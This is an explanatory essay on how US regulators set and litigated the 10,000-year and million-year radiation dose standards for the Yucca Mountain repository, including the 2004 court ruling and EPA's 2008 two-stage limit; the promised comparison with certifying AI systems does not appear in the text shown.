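# Showing that Yucca Mountain would comply for up to a million years, and the parallel with certifying AI systems

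## The repository and the question regulators had to answer

Yucca Mountain is a series of volcanic ridges in the desert of southern Nevada, about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas. In 1987 the US Congress made it the only place where the federal government could prepare a permanent underground repository for the country's spent nuclear fuel. US law required the Department of Energy (DOE) to show, before building, that the radiation dose to people living nearby would stay within a limit for 10,000 years and, after a lawsuit, for a million years. In June 2008 DOE applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to build the repository, but the NRC never decided whether to grant it.

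### The waste

Spent nuclear fuel is fuel that has been removed from a reactor after use and has not been reprocessed (separated into its constituents). High-level radioactive waste is the residue that reprocessing leaves. *The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982* (2004), a Department of Energy (DOE) reprint of the governing statute with its amendments, defines both. DOE expected about 90 percent of the waste in Yucca Mountain to be spent fuel from commercial power plants and the rest to be high-level waste from the nuclear weapons programme.

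By 2003 American reactors had produced roughly 49,000 metric tons of spent fuel, and the total was expected to reach 105,000 by 2035. These figures come from *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit on the disputes over Yucca Mountain. Most of the fuel was stored at the reactors that had used it, and the country had more than 100 temporary storage sites in 39 states. The Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2018) reported that the United States still had no permanent disposal facility for the fuel.

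Spent fuel contains radioactive substances that decay at very different rates. A half-life is the time in which half the atoms of a radioactive substance decay, so the fraction left after t years is (1/2)^(t/T), where T is the half-life. Strontium-90 and caesium-137, which give off most of the early heat, have half-lives of around 30 years, so about a thousandth of them remains after three centuries. Iodine-129 has a half-life of about 17 million years, and neptunium-237 has one of over 2 million. More than 99 percent of each would remain after 10,000 years, and some 96 percent of the iodine and more than 70 percent of the neptunium would remain after a million.

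A long half-life also means that a given quantity decays slowly and so gives off less radiation each year. Gram for gram, iodine-129 is a much weaker source than caesium-137. It matters for disposal because it will outlast any container and then have a very long time to travel.

### From the tunnels to a well

Buried fuel does little harm while it stays in place, and water is the main thing that could move it. *About Yucca Mountain Standards*, an official description of the site, puts rainfall there at under seven inches a year. Evaporation, plants and runoff typically keep more than 90 percent of the rain from soaking in. DOE's application, quoted in NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review*, estimated that between less than 2 and about 83 millimetres a year would soak into the ground, with the highest values in the cooler, wetter climates DOE projected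 for the future.

That remainder seeps down through layers of tuff, a rock that forms from volcanic ash. Some of it could drip onto the metal in the tunnels and help corrode it over thousands of years. Once a container has a hole, water can get in, dissolve some of the waste and carry it down to the water table, the level below which water fills the rock completely. Groundwater would then carry the contamination sideways, first through volcanic rock and then through sand and gravel, towards Amargosa Valley, where people could pump up the water for drinking and irrigation.

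Water would carry waste out of the repository slowly. A volcanic eruption through the repository could also throw waste into the air with the ash, some radioactive carbon could escape upwards as gas, and a future drilling crew could unknowingly bore into a container. DOE had to analyse eruption and drilling as well, but the choice of site and most of the design were meant to keep water away from the waste.

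### The planned repository

The plan was to dig long horizontal tunnels, more than fifty in the version the court described, each over 16 feet wide and 2,000 feet long. They would hold up to 70,000 metric tons of waste. That limit was legal and unrelated to the mountain's capacity. Congress required NRC to forbid anything above it until a second repository was in operation. Because 105,000 tons of spent fuel were expected by 2035, Yucca Mountain alone would not be enough under the cap.

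The usual description puts the tunnels about 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table, but some parts would be closer to the water. In its application, DOE put the shortest distance to the water table at about 690 feet in the present climate and more than 617 feet in a wetter one. At all of these distances, the waste would sit in the unsaturated zone, where the rock's pores hold air as well as water.

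In each tunnel, metal cylinders called waste packages would lie end to end on a bed of steel and crushed rock. Before closing the repository, DOE would cover them with drip shields. *Lesson 3 Reading Lesson*, a school text on the project, describes the shields as corrosion-resistant titanium that keeps off dripping water and falling rock. The packages and shields are part of the engineered barriers, which people build. The natural barriers are the rock above the tunnels, which limits how much water reaches them, and the rock below, which slows whatever leaks out.

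During the project, DOE came to rely less on the mountain and more on engineered barriers. In 1988 it planned to use a small, thin-walled canister and counted mainly on the rock, through which it thought groundwater would take tens of thousands of years to travel. By 2001 the design had large multi-walled packages under drip shields, which DOE expected to provide most of the protection for at least the first 10,000 years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described this change in an economic assessment of its own rule, *Public-Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001). Twelve years of studying the site had revealed uncertainties, and DOE could either investigate the rock for longer or build barriers that made the uncertainties matter less. It leaned towards building, partly because some questions about the rock might stay open however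 much testing it did. That was a reasonable choice, but it made much of the safety case depend on manufactured metal, which had no record comparable to that of rock millions of years old.

DOE planned on roughly a century of construction, loading and monitoring, with closure around 2117. Until then, DOE had to be able to take the waste out. Afterwards, the barriers were supposed to work without human help. DOE would still have had to oversee the site, but it could not assume future monitoring or guards when it calculated whether the repository met the dose limits.

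### Three laws and three agencies

Congress built the system in three steps. The first, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, made permanent disposal a federal job, charged the cost to the companies that produce nuclear power, and divided the work among three agencies. DOE would find a site, then design, build and run the repository. EPA would set the limits that protect the public. NRC would write licensing rules consistent with EPA's limits and decide whether DOE had shown that the repository met them.

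The 1982 Act also required DOE to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the President for detailed study. DOE chose Deaf Smith County in Texas, Hanford in Washington State, and Yucca Mountain. A state that objected to the final choice could block it unless both houses of Congress voted to override.

Studying three sites at once was slow and expensive, and in the Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 1987 Congress told DOE to study only Yucca Mountain. If the site proved unsuitable, DOE was to stop work and ask Congress for instructions. Congress also excused DOE from considering other sites, or alternatives to burial, in its environmental impact statement. This changed the purpose of the later science. Under the original plan, the studies would have helped to rank three sites, and a ranking can still be correct despite large errors if they affect all the sites alike.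 With only one site left, the decision depended on whether the projected dose fell below a fixed limit. The restriction was still in place in 2025, when Beyond Nuclear's *Proposed NWPA and AEA Amendments*, an advocacy proposal, asked Congress to remove Yucca Mountain's designation as the sole site DOE may consider.

The third law, the Energy Policy Act of 1992, dealt with the limit itself. In 1985, EPA had issued general standards for all such repositories. They capped how much radioactive material could escape over 10,000 years, at a level meant to limit fatal cancers to 1,000 over that time for a repository holding 100,000 metric tons. Some in Congress doubted that caps on particular substances, including radioactive carbon, did much to protect health. The 1992 Act therefore ordered EPA to write a standard for Yucca Mountain alone, expressed as a maximum annual dose to individual members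 of the public. It also required the standard to be "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, a phrase that was decisive in the later lawsuit. NRC then had a year to bring its own rules into line.

The Academy's committee reported in 1995. EPA published its standard, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV*, in June 2001, and NRC issued its matching rules that November. In 2002 the Energy Secretary and the President recommended the site, Nevada objected, and Congress overrode the objection.

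### What a millirem is

The standard gives doses in millirem (mrem), a unit that measures radiation by its likely effect on the body. One hundred millirem equal one millisievert, the unit most other countries use. NRC's *Doses in Our Daily Lives* puts the average American's dose at about 620 mrem a year, half of it from natural sources such as radon in the air. NRC adds that, in general, nobody has shown that a yearly dose of that size causes harm. The table compares this dose with figures from NRC's *Personal Annual Radiation Dose Calculator*, EPA's *Radiation Protection* and, for air travel, an official estimate reported in Cronkite News' *Exposed*.

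| Source of radiation | Dose in mrem | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Living near a nuclear power plant | under 1 | EPA |
| Dental X-ray | 1.5 | NRC |
| One flight across the United States | 3.5 | Cronkite News |
| Chest X-ray | 10 | NRC |
| Food and drinking water, per year | 30 | NRC |
| NRC's limit for members of the public, per year | 100 | NRC |
| Natural background, per year | about 310 | NRC |
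| Full-body CT scan | 1,000 | NRC |
| NRC's limit for radiation workers, per year | 5,000 | NRC |

EPA's first limit for Yucca Mountain was 15 mrem a year, the dose from one and a half chest X-rays. The comparison is useful mainly for scale, because a patient agrees to an X-ray and benefits from it, whereas people near a leaking repository would receive their dose every year, on top of natural background, from waste that other people left. Regulators treat doses this small as added risk. The Academy's committee suggested starting from a yearly risk of harm to health between one in a million and one in 100,000, which corresponds to roughly 2 to 20 mrem a year.

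### A decision ahead of its evidence

DOE could not test a repository in advance the way an aircraft manufacturer flies a prototype before carrying passengers, because the only full test of a repository is to fill it, seal it and wait. The Academy committee's report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (National Research Council, 1995), acknowledged at the outset that setting any standard for the site assumed the agencies could judge, with some confidence, how a repository would behave over periods too long for experiment.

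The repository had to comply for far longer than anyone could study it. Recorded human history covers about 5,000 years, half of the shorter compliance period of 10,000 years. DOE planned to monitor the repository for a century before closing it, which is 1 percent of 10,000 years and 0.01 percent of a million. The statute gave NRC three years to decide on an application, four at most. It also let DOE use radioactive material while studying the site only if NRC agreed that it was necessary and DOE could retrieve all of it. The amount could not exceed the equivalent of 10 metric tons of spent fuel, one seven-thousandth of the planned load.

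NRC tried to reduce the problem by splitting its approval into stages. DOE would need separate approvals to build the repository, bring in waste, close the repository and end the licence. NRC accepted that it would know less at the first stage than at later ones, and DOE would keep testing its assumptions between stages. This protects against errors that show up early, such as wetter rock than expected or metal that corrodes quickly in the first decades. It protects much less against errors that emerge slowly. If packages modelled to last 200,000 years were going to fail after 40,000, a century of observation might not reveal the difference.

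The radiation dose people receive depends not only on the repository's rock and metal but also on where and how they live near Yucca Mountain in the distant future. The National Research Council said science cannot predict this, so somebody had to choose the assumptions about it as a matter of policy.

EPA had anticipated most of these problems in 1982, when it first proposed general standards for repositories. It reasoned that regulators could enforce such a standard only while the repository was being developed and operated, before the period the standard was meant to protect. The standard would also have to cover unintended releases and allow for large uncertainties. By 2001 NRC had settled on a performance assessment as the substitute for the missing test. This is a computer calculation of how the whole repository behaves and what dose results, and NRC called a sufficiently credible one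 the best means of informing its decision. It also required DOE to describe the uncertainties, check the calculation against other evidence as far as practicable, and offer grounds for confidence that did not depend on the calculation.

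## The 10,000-year limit and the court that struck it down

A performance assessment can cover any number of years, so EPA had to decide how many would count towards a licence. Its 2001 rule for Yucca Mountain set the limit at 10,000 years. EPA had used that figure for repositories in general since 1982, and a federal court had upheld it in 1987. Another federal court struck it down in 2004 because, after the 1987 ruling, Congress had required EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, and the Academy had not recommended a 10,000-year limit.

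### Where the figure came from

EPA proposed the 10,000-year period in 1982 and adopted it in 1985 in its general repository standards (40 CFR 191). The main requirement capped the total radioactivity that could escape during that period. In the Federal Register (1985), EPA explained that 10,000 years seemed long enough to distinguish repositories that isolate waste well from those that isolate it poorly. It was also short enough to make major geologic changes unlikely, so modellers might reasonably project how a repository would perform. EPA expected a repository that met the cap for 10,000 years to keep protecting people well after that.

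The cap applied to a running total, which can only grow, so EPA had to give it an end date. It set the cap by estimating deaths. It calculated that model repositories would cause between about ten and a little over a hundred premature deaths from cancer in 10,000 years. That was well under the 1,000 deaths the cap allowed, which average one every ten years. EPA also estimated that the uranium ore needed to make the fuel would have caused between 10 and 100,000 deaths over the same period if nobody had mined it. (One thousand is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.) EPA called its own figure speculative, useful for comparing risks but not a forecast of real deaths.

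A panel of EPA's Science Advisory Board, a group of outside scientists, supported the 10,000-year period. It thought that modellers could extend their methods that far with reasonable confidence, and that volcanism or a new ice age was unlikely in that time. Some members of the public wanted 50,000 to 500,000 years, but EPA answered that they had not suggested an effective way to handle the extra uncertainty. EPA did work with DOE on site-selection guidelines, under which DOE would compare projected releases from rival sites over 100,000 years. That comparison became unnecessary in 1987, when Congress left DOE with a single site.

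The cap applied only to total releases, so a repository could meet it and still badly contaminate the nearest wells. EPA acknowledged that somebody who drank such water might receive several rem (several thousand mrem) a year, around ten times natural background or more. It therefore added a yearly limit of 25 mrem to an individual's whole body, but applied it only for the first 1,000 years. EPA argued that to show compliance for much longer, DOE would have to predict the contamination in every possible groundwater path around the site, at every depth down to 2,500 feet.

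Both periods were challenged in court. In the First Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), Minnesota argued that the 10,000-year period had no scientific or technical basis, and lost. The judges found EPA's reasons rational and said that courts should defer most to an agency when it makes scientific decisions in its own field at the limits of what is known.

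The environmental groups successfully challenged the 1,000-year limit, pointing out that it would lapse at about the time EPA expected serious contamination to begin. The First Circuit was troubled that EPA had created the limit to protect individuals, yet defended its short duration on the ground that a longer one would do little for the population as a whole. EPA's own analysis suggested that very good copper canisters, or a site in salt, could protect individuals for 10,000 years. The judges told EPA to reconsider the 1,000-year limit or explain it better, but did not find that the limit was wrong.

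EPA reissued the general standards in December 1993, now with an individual limit that ran for 10,000 years. Congress had exempted Yucca Mountain from them the year before, but EPA still used them as a model for the Yucca Mountain rule. EPA had taken the 10,000-year period from a cap on a running total, which needs an end date, and applied it to a cap on a yearly dose, which a regulator can apply to any year.

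### The Academy's advice

Robert Fri of the research institute Resources for the Future led the Academy's fifteen-member committee, which included geologists, engineers and radiation specialists. It held five open meetings and invited more than 50 scientists and engineers. In its 1995 report, the committee departed from EPA's general standards in several ways. It advised replacing the cap on total releases with a limit on the risk to individuals, measured for the small group of people likely to face the highest risk.

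The committee found "no scientific basis" for stopping at 10,000 years. It thought specialists could assess most physical and geologic aspects of the repository for as long as the region's basic geology stayed stable, which it put at around a million years. Calculations it had seen suggested that the risk might peak tens or hundreds of thousands of years after disposal, or later. It therefore recommended judging compliance at the time of peak risk within that million years. It warned that a 10,000-year limit might be inconsistent with protecting public health, and cited criticism, in an earlier Research Council study, that the limit made compliance "rather easy".

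*Assessing Compliance*, the chapter on method in the National Academies' report, explains why the committee thought a million-year calculation was reasonable. Earth scientists routinely work on timescales this long, and conditions deep underground change very slowly, which is one of the main reasons for burying waste there. Even a change of climate at the surface would probably have little effect at depth. Earthquakes happen much faster, but the calculation can handle them if the greatest risk depends on whether a large one ever happens and not on exactly when.

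The committee also doubted that a shorter period would make the answer more certain. Much of the uncertainty about a site comes from not knowing the rock between the boreholes, which is as true for year 100 as for year 100,000. More drilling would help only up to a point, since boreholes can damage the barrier they are meant to measure. How long the waste packages last may matter more over a short period. If a package will fail at some unknown time between 5,000 and 50,000 years from now, the dose in year 8,000 depends heavily on whether it has failed yet. By year 100,000 it has certainly failed, and the date of failure matters much less.

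These are good arguments against treating 10,000 years as a natural boundary, but the distant future is still hard to calculate. The committee accepted that uncertainty about most properties of the site keeps growing with time. It told readers not to take the results as accurate predictions, and aimed for "a reasonable level of confidence" instead of proof. It worried most that analysts might have misunderstood how the site works, an error that could invalidate the whole calculation and be difficult or impossible to detect. This problem came up again in the dispute over validating DOE's models.

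Human behaviour was the large exception, because the committee thought that today's habits could be extrapolated with reasonable confidence only for decades, or for a few centuries at most. It wanted regulators to settle their assumptions about future people openly, before licensing began. This limit on prediction does not support a 10,000-year period, because if nobody can foresee how people will live in the year 2500, regulators must rely on assumptions for year 10,000 as much as for year 1,000,000.

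The committee was careful to separate science from policy, though it did not think the border between them was sharp. It did not recommend an acceptable level of risk or say whether Yucca Mountain could meet the eventual standard. It also said that the choice of compliance period had policy aspects it had not addressed. For example, EPA might want consistent rules for all kinds of long-lived hazardous waste. That remark later became an important part of EPA's defence.

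### EPA's reasons for keeping 10,000 years

EPA published a draft rule in August 1999 with a 10,000-year period and asked for comments on the Academy's alternative, a period long enough to cover the peak dose. Lake Barrett, the acting director of DOE's waste office, replied that a significantly longer period would be "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". DOE knew better than anyone what demonstrating compliance would involve, but as the future applicant it would also benefit from an easier test. Nevada asked EPA to adopt the Academy's alternative.

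The final rule of June 2001 kept the 10,000 years. EPA openly acknowledged the Academy's recommendation and called it impractical for regulatory decisions. Its main technical argument concerned models. A computer can produce a dose for year 800,000 as readily as for year 80, but EPA insisted that the ability to produce a projection does not make the projection meaningful, or reliable enough to support a decision. It doubted that models could do that over tens to hundreds of thousands of years. The D.C. Circuit later listed five further considerations that EPA had given:

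1. EPA already used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous materials.
2. Its general standards for nuclear waste used 10,000 years, and they covered the same types of waste.
3. Many repository programmes in other countries used 10,000 years.
4. No radiation programme anywhere had regulated for as long as the peak dose might require, and a shorter period would put more emphasis on what people can control, such as the repository's design.
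5. Projections of human exposure become very uncertain over long periods, and the Academy might not have fully considered changes in climate, in the living environment and in human behaviour.

Most of this is an argument from consistency, and it described existing practice roughly correctly. According to *Nuclear Waste and the Distant Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, 10,000 years already applied to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, and no hazardous waste had a longer compliance period. Clark (2009), a conference paper on EPA's standard, still listed only Switzerland as having a numerical limit that applied for as long as a million years. But the American precedents were largely EPA's own, and they went back to a rule whose main limit was a cap on total releases. They do not show that 10,000 years suits a limit on yearly dose at a site where the dose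 may peak much later.

The point about design is also weaker than it looks. By then DOE was relying mostly on the waste packages and drip shields for the first 10,000 years, so a limit that ended there would mainly have tested those metal barriers, and could have expired before containment depended much on the rock. The environmental groups had made the same kind of objection to the 1,000-year limit in 1987.

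The argument about models is the strongest, and nothing in the Academy's report refutes it. The committee agreed that long projections were not predictions. It disagreed with EPA about how reliable a projection must be before a regulator can use it to grant or refuse a licence, which is partly a question of policy. But doubt about long projections is not by itself a reason to stop at 10,000 years in particular. EPA also required DOE to calculate the peak dose beyond 10,000 years and publish it in the environmental impact statement, but set no limit on that dose.

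EPA still had to reconcile its choice with the 1992 Act's phrase "based upon and consistent with". It said it had used the report as a starting point, and that the Act did not require it to adopt the recommendations mechanically.

### Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA

The case is named after the nuclear industry's trade association, which thought part of the rule was too strict. The challenge to the 10,000-year limit came from Nevada and a group of environmental organisations. Three judges of the D.C. Circuit decided the case on July 9, 2004, in an unsigned opinion.

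Before the court could reach the merits, it needed at least one petitioner with standing. A plaintiff in a federal court must show an injury that is "actual or imminent", that the defendant caused it, and that the court could remedy it. Standing seems hard to show when the harm may be thousands of years away and the people who would suffer it do not exist yet. The environmental groups relied on Ed Goedhart, a member of two of them, who lived and worked in Amargosa Valley, eighteen miles from the mountain. He feared that a lax standard would let waste contaminate his community's groundwater. The judges accepted that the contamination might not arrive for millennia, but they considered living near land where the government planned to bury the waste a sufficient harm in itself, as earlier judges had for people living beside a landfill. EPA had also conceded that the highest potential doses fell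 within the town's boundaries.

It then applied a two-step test from a 1984 Supreme Court decision, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question and, if so, enforced Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable. Agencies usually won at this second step.

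The court found the phrase "based upon and consistent with" ambiguous. It had recently held that "based on" need not mean "based solely on", and in an older case it had read "consistent with" to require compatibility, not exact correspondence. The congressional report on the 1992 Act also supported a looser reading, since its drafters wanted the Academy to give expert guidance but left EPA the authority to set the standard.

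EPA argued at the first step that Congress had wanted 10,000 years. It noted that the Act used that number in a question for the Academy about people breaching the repository's barriers, and that Congress knew the First Circuit had upheld the figure in 1987. The judges were not persuaded, because another part of the same section required EPA to rely on the Academy in setting its standard.

So EPA reached the second step, where it needed only a reasonable reading of the statute, and it still lost. The judges thought it had rejected the Academy's advice rather than adapted it, and had adopted a number that the Academy's committee had rejected. They compared the case with one from 2000, in which a statute required a fishing quota to be consistent with a conservation plan and the agency chose a quota with an 18 percent chance of meeting the plan's conservation target. An ambiguous phrase leaves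 an agency some room, but the court thought both agencies had gone outside any realistic meaning of the words.

EPA had three replies, and the judges rejected each of them:

- The Academy had acknowledged that the choice of period involved policy. The court called this "far too thin a reed". A remark about policy aspects could not turn a recommendation to cover the peak into permission to stop well before it.
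- The Academy had found human behaviour unpredictable beyond a few centuries. But it had known this when it rejected the 10,000-year limit.
- The rule did require DOE to calculate the peak dose. But DOE did not have to keep that dose below any limit.

The judges added that if EPA had started from the Academy's recommendation to cover the peak, and then adjusted it for policy concerns that the Academy had not considered, "this might be a very different case". They said EPA could either write a standard consistent with the advice or ask Congress for permission to depart from it. EPA took the first option and adopted a two-stage limit in 2008 (EPA 2008).

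Almost all the other challenges failed. The court rejected the industry association's objection to a separate limit on radioactivity in groundwater. It also rejected Nevada's argument that Congress had unconstitutionally singled out the state, because it saw the choice of Yucca Mountain as a proper use of Congress's power over federal land. It declined to review the decisions by DOE and the President that had led to that choice. The court upheld NRC's licensing rules, including their "reasonable expectation" standard of proof, except where they repeated the 10,000-year limit.

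Nevada also attacked the size of the controlled area, the zone around the repository that EPA set aside as part of the natural barrier. It could extend about 18 kilometres to the south, the direction in which the groundwater flows. DOE could calculate the dose at its edge, for a hypothetical resident called the reasonably maximally exposed individual. Nevada argued that people might live and farm closer. EPA's figures showed that irrigation was uneconomic where the water lay more than 300 feet down, as it generally does nearer the mountain. The judges called EPA's assumption that present economic conditions would last indefinitely "odd", but Nevada had not challenged it, and they upheld the boundary.

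### What the ruling settled

The court decided the case on the statute. It did not find that scientists can make predictions a million years ahead, or that 10,000 years was too short to be safe. *Yucca Mountain Standards Cover Longer Term Exposure* (Environmental Protection, 2008) pointed out that the court did not rule that the standard failed to protect people. Nevada had argued separately that the period was arbitrary, which might have led the judges to consider the science, but they did not reach that argument because they had already decided the case.

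In 1987, EPA needed only a rational explanation for its 10,000-year limit, and it persuaded the First Circuit that reliable assessments were unattainable beyond that point. In 2001 it gave much the same explanation, with more experience behind it, but lost because the 1992 Act required it to follow a particular adviser. If Congress had instead named EPA's own Science Advisory Board, whose panel had endorsed 10,000 years in the 1980s, the limit might well have survived.

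The court held that if EPA thought the Academy was wrong, it had to persuade Congress and could not decide the matter itself. EPA would therefore have lost even if the Academy had been too optimistic in judging million-year projections feasible, so the ruling is not evidence that such projections are reliable.

### The same case after Loper Bright

A court could no longer reason in quite this way, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may take guidance from an agency's reading, particularly if the agency has held it consistently since the law was new, but they may not accept it merely because the text is ambiguous and the reading is reasonable.

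The result would very probably be the same for the 10,000-year rule. EPA lost under a test that favoured it, so it would be even less likely to win without that advantage. The opinion would be shorter, however. A court would determine the best meaning of "based upon and consistent with", and then decide whether a standard that the Academy had specifically rejected fits it.

The change would matter more for the kind of rule that the 2004 judges said might survive. Under *Chevron*, EPA could have started from the peak dose, made adjustments, and relied on the court to accept any reasonable view of how much adjustment the Act allowed. Today a court would decide that itself. EPA could still argue that Congress left it to decide how to combine the Academy's advice with policy, because *Loper Bright* also requires judges to respect a statute that gives an agency discretion, and the 1992 Act expressly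 directs EPA to write the standard. Nevada could answer that the words "consistent with" limit that discretion, and that the limit is a question of law for the judges. A court could reasonably side with either on a rule that kept the long period but loosened the dose limit within it.

*Loper Bright* changed much less about how courts review the science in such cases, because it dealt with the meaning of statutes. Courts still review an agency's factual and technical judgments under a separate, more lenient test, which requires the agency to have considered the evidence and explained itself rationally. The First Circuit used that test to uphold the 10,000-year limit in 1987. A court today could still defer to EPA on whether a model's results for the distant future are good enough to use, if the statute left that question to EPA.

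## The two-stage limit that replaced it

After the 2004 ruling, some commenters urged EPA to keep the 10,000-year period and justify it better, since the judges had hinted that a differently argued rule might survive. EPA thought a longer period was the more direct response to the ruling. It kept its limit of 15 mrem a year for the first 10,000 years and added a higher limit for later years. It proposed 350 mrem a year for that second limit in August 2005, then set the final limit at 100 mrem in September 2008, nearly four months after DOE had applied for its licence.

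| | 2001 rule | 2005 proposal | 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose, first 10,000 years | 15 mrem (mean) | 15 mrem (mean) | 15 mrem (mean) |
| Yearly dose, 10,000 to 1 million years | no limit | 350 mrem (median) | 100 mrem (mean) |
| Groundwater limits | 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 10,000 years |

The Academy had said only that the site's geology would stay stable for a period "on the order of" a million years, and some commenters thought this could mean ten million. EPA fixed the figure at exactly one million because it feared that the parties to the licensing case might otherwise argue endlessly about whether a late peak fell inside the period.

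### Colorado minus Amargosa Valley

EPA based the 350 mrem limit on a difference in natural background radiation. Several international bodies had suggested natural radiation as a yardstick for doses in the very distant future, when the calculations become too uncertain to compare with an ordinary limit. EPA put natural background at about 350 mrem a year in Amargosa Valley and an average of 700 in Colorado, a difference of 350. A resident of Amargosa Valley who received the full permitted dose from the repository would therefore get about as much radiation in total as the average Coloradan gets from nature.

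The result depended heavily on the choice of state. EPA picked Colorado because it was western, fairly populous and reasonably similar to Nevada. South Dakota, at 963 mrem, would have given a limit above 600 mrem. EPA also tried averaging the 32 states with more background radiation than Nevada and subtracting Nevada's average, which gave about 200 mrem.

The figure for Amargosa Valley was weak too. Most of it came from radon, a radioactive gas that collects indoors. EPA had no radon data for the town, so it assumed a level 25 percent above the national average. Commenters pointed out that about 90 percent of the residents lived in mobile homes, which affects how much radon they breathe, and some wanted a different formula for converting radon into dose. Many rejected using natural radiation to decide how much an engineered facility may add. By 2008 EPA had concluded that no generally accepted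 way existed to do the calculation for Amargosa Valley, and it abandoned the method.

EPA replaced it with 100 mrem, a figure it had considered and decided against in 2005. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose advice many governments follow, recommends that members of the public receive no more than 100 mrem a year from artificial sources, excluding medical, workplace and accidental exposure. The European Union requires its members to adopt that limit, and NRC applies it to the facilities it licenses. The new figure had much stronger backing than the old one, but it was not wholly independent of natural background, since the Commission had chosen it partly because people receive about that much from natural sources other than radon.

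### Median or mean

A performance assessment produces many dose estimates because DOE runs its model repeatedly, using different plausible values each time for things it does not know exactly, such as how fast a metal corrodes. NRC needs a single number that summarizes these estimates to compare them with a limit.

Suppose DOE makes 100 runs, and 90 give a dose of 10 mrem while the other 10 give 2,000. The median, the middle value when the results are sorted, is 10 mrem. The mean is (90 × 10 + 10 × 2,000) / 100 = 209 mrem. Under a limit of 100 mrem, the repository would pass if the limit applied to the median but fail if it applied to the mean. If the ten bad runs gave 20,000 mrem each, the mean would rise to 2,009 and the median would still be 10.

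In 2005 EPA wanted to use the median dose for the period after 10,000 years because extreme results don't affect the median. Analysts who are unsure of a value often choose a pessimistic one to be safe, and several such choices together can produce very high calculated doses that may be physically improbable. In some of DOE's earlier calculations, which assumed an early volcanic or human intrusion, the mean at certain times was higher than 95 percent of the individual results. EPA doubted that such a mean could represent the repository's expected performance.

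EPA considered two alternatives. The first was the geometric mean (multiply the n results together and take the nth root), which reduces the effect of high values but falls to zero if any run gives no dose, and becomes much lower if some doses are extremely small. The second was to require at least 10 percent of the runs to give 15 mrem or less and allow no more than 10 percent above some upper limit, perhaps 350 mrem. The invented result above would just pass that test, however bad its ten worst runs were. EPA rejected the test partly because, like the median, it doesn't measure how far the worst runs exceed the limit.

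If the limit is meant to control risk, there is a strong argument for using the mean. EPA assumes that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose, at 5.75 fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each rem (1,000 mrem). If all 100 runs are equally likely to be right, a person's chance of a fatal cancer from one year's exposure therefore depends on the mean dose. In the example, that chance is about 1.2 in 10,000, but a regulator who used the median would estimate about a twentieth of that. Excessive pessimism in the model is a real problem, but DOE can correct it with better assumptions. Using the median instead would also hide bad outcomes that are unlikely but possible.

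EPA had written in 2005 that the Academy had not specified a measure, but commenters found a sentence in the Academy's 1995 report recommending "that the mean values of calculations be the basis for comparison". EPA had already lost one case for departing from the Academy's recommendations, so it adopted the mean for the whole million years. Switching to the mean may have mattered as much as cutting the limit from 350 mrem to 100. The invented repository would have passed the 2005 test easily, with 10 mrem against a limit of 350, but it fails the 2008 test because its mean dose is 209 mrem and the limit is 100.

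### Why not 15 millirem throughout?

Many commenters thought the ruling required EPA to extend the 15 mrem limit to a million years. EPA answered that the Academy had expressly declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, and that the court had objected only to the length of the compliance period.

EPA's main reason for a higher limit was uncertainty, and it tried to measure how fast that uncertainty grows. It took a simplified model of the site, removed the drip shields and some other engineered barriers, and had just enough waste packages fail to give a mean dose of exactly 15 mrem at 10,000 years. Then it ran the model forward to the peak dose with no further package failures, so that any additional spread in the results came from the natural part of the system. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles widened about a hundredfold. EPA concluded that, so far ahead, a model could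 not meaningfully distinguish a repository that gives 15 mrem from one that gives somewhat more.

That is a good reason to distrust small differences between projected doses, but it does not show that the limit should be higher. In its *Petition for Review* (2008), which opened its lawsuit against the rule, the State of Nevada objected that EPA had assumed without justification that uncertainty can only make projected doses too high. If the true dose might be ten times the projection, a cautious regulator could just as well set a lower limit. Nevada also complained that EPA had allowed for the same uncertainty several times over.

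Robert Fri, who had led the Academy's committee, gave EPA a better argument for a higher limit when he testified to the Senate in March 2006, speaking for himself. DOE must calculate the dose to a hypothetical person who always lives where the contamination is worst. The committee had preferred a less pessimistic method that allowed for the chance that nobody would be living there. Fri thought that keeping DOE's assumption and the 15 mrem limit while extending the period to a million years risked "excessive conservatism", and that a higher limit was one way to avoid it. Unlike the argument from uncertainty, this gives a reason why the projected dose would be too high. But Fri did not say how much higher the limit should be, and he offered no opinion on 350 mrem.

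EPA also argued that geologic disposal had always implied that doses would eventually rise. Where the rock alone cannot hold the waste, engineered barriers provide much of the containment for the first 10,000 years, and nobody should expect the site to perform better once they fail.

EPA kept the 15 mrem limit for the early period in case packages failed sooner than DOE expected, and to give people near Yucca Mountain at least as much protection as people near the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. But it acknowledged that the early limit might never affect whether the repository complied, because a repository that leaked enough to exceed 15 mrem within 10,000 years would very probably exceed the later limit of 100 mrem too.

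With two fixed limits, the permitted dose rises almost sevenfold at year 10,000, although neither the mountain nor the model changes suddenly then. In 2005 EPA considered a limit that rose gradually as uncertainty grew, but found no defensible way to choose the steps.

### The groundwater limits

EPA's separate limits for groundwater still end after 10,000 years. Many commenters asked EPA to extend them to the peak, but it refused to consider the request, saying that the ruling had not affected those limits. The ruling rested on the Academy's advice, which the groundwater limits could not contradict because the Academy had made no recommendation about them. EPA had set them under its own policy of protecting water supplies.

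After year 10,000, the standard therefore limits contaminated water only through the dose to the hypothetical resident, who may receive up to 100 mrem from water, food and all other routes combined.

### What the present owes the distant future

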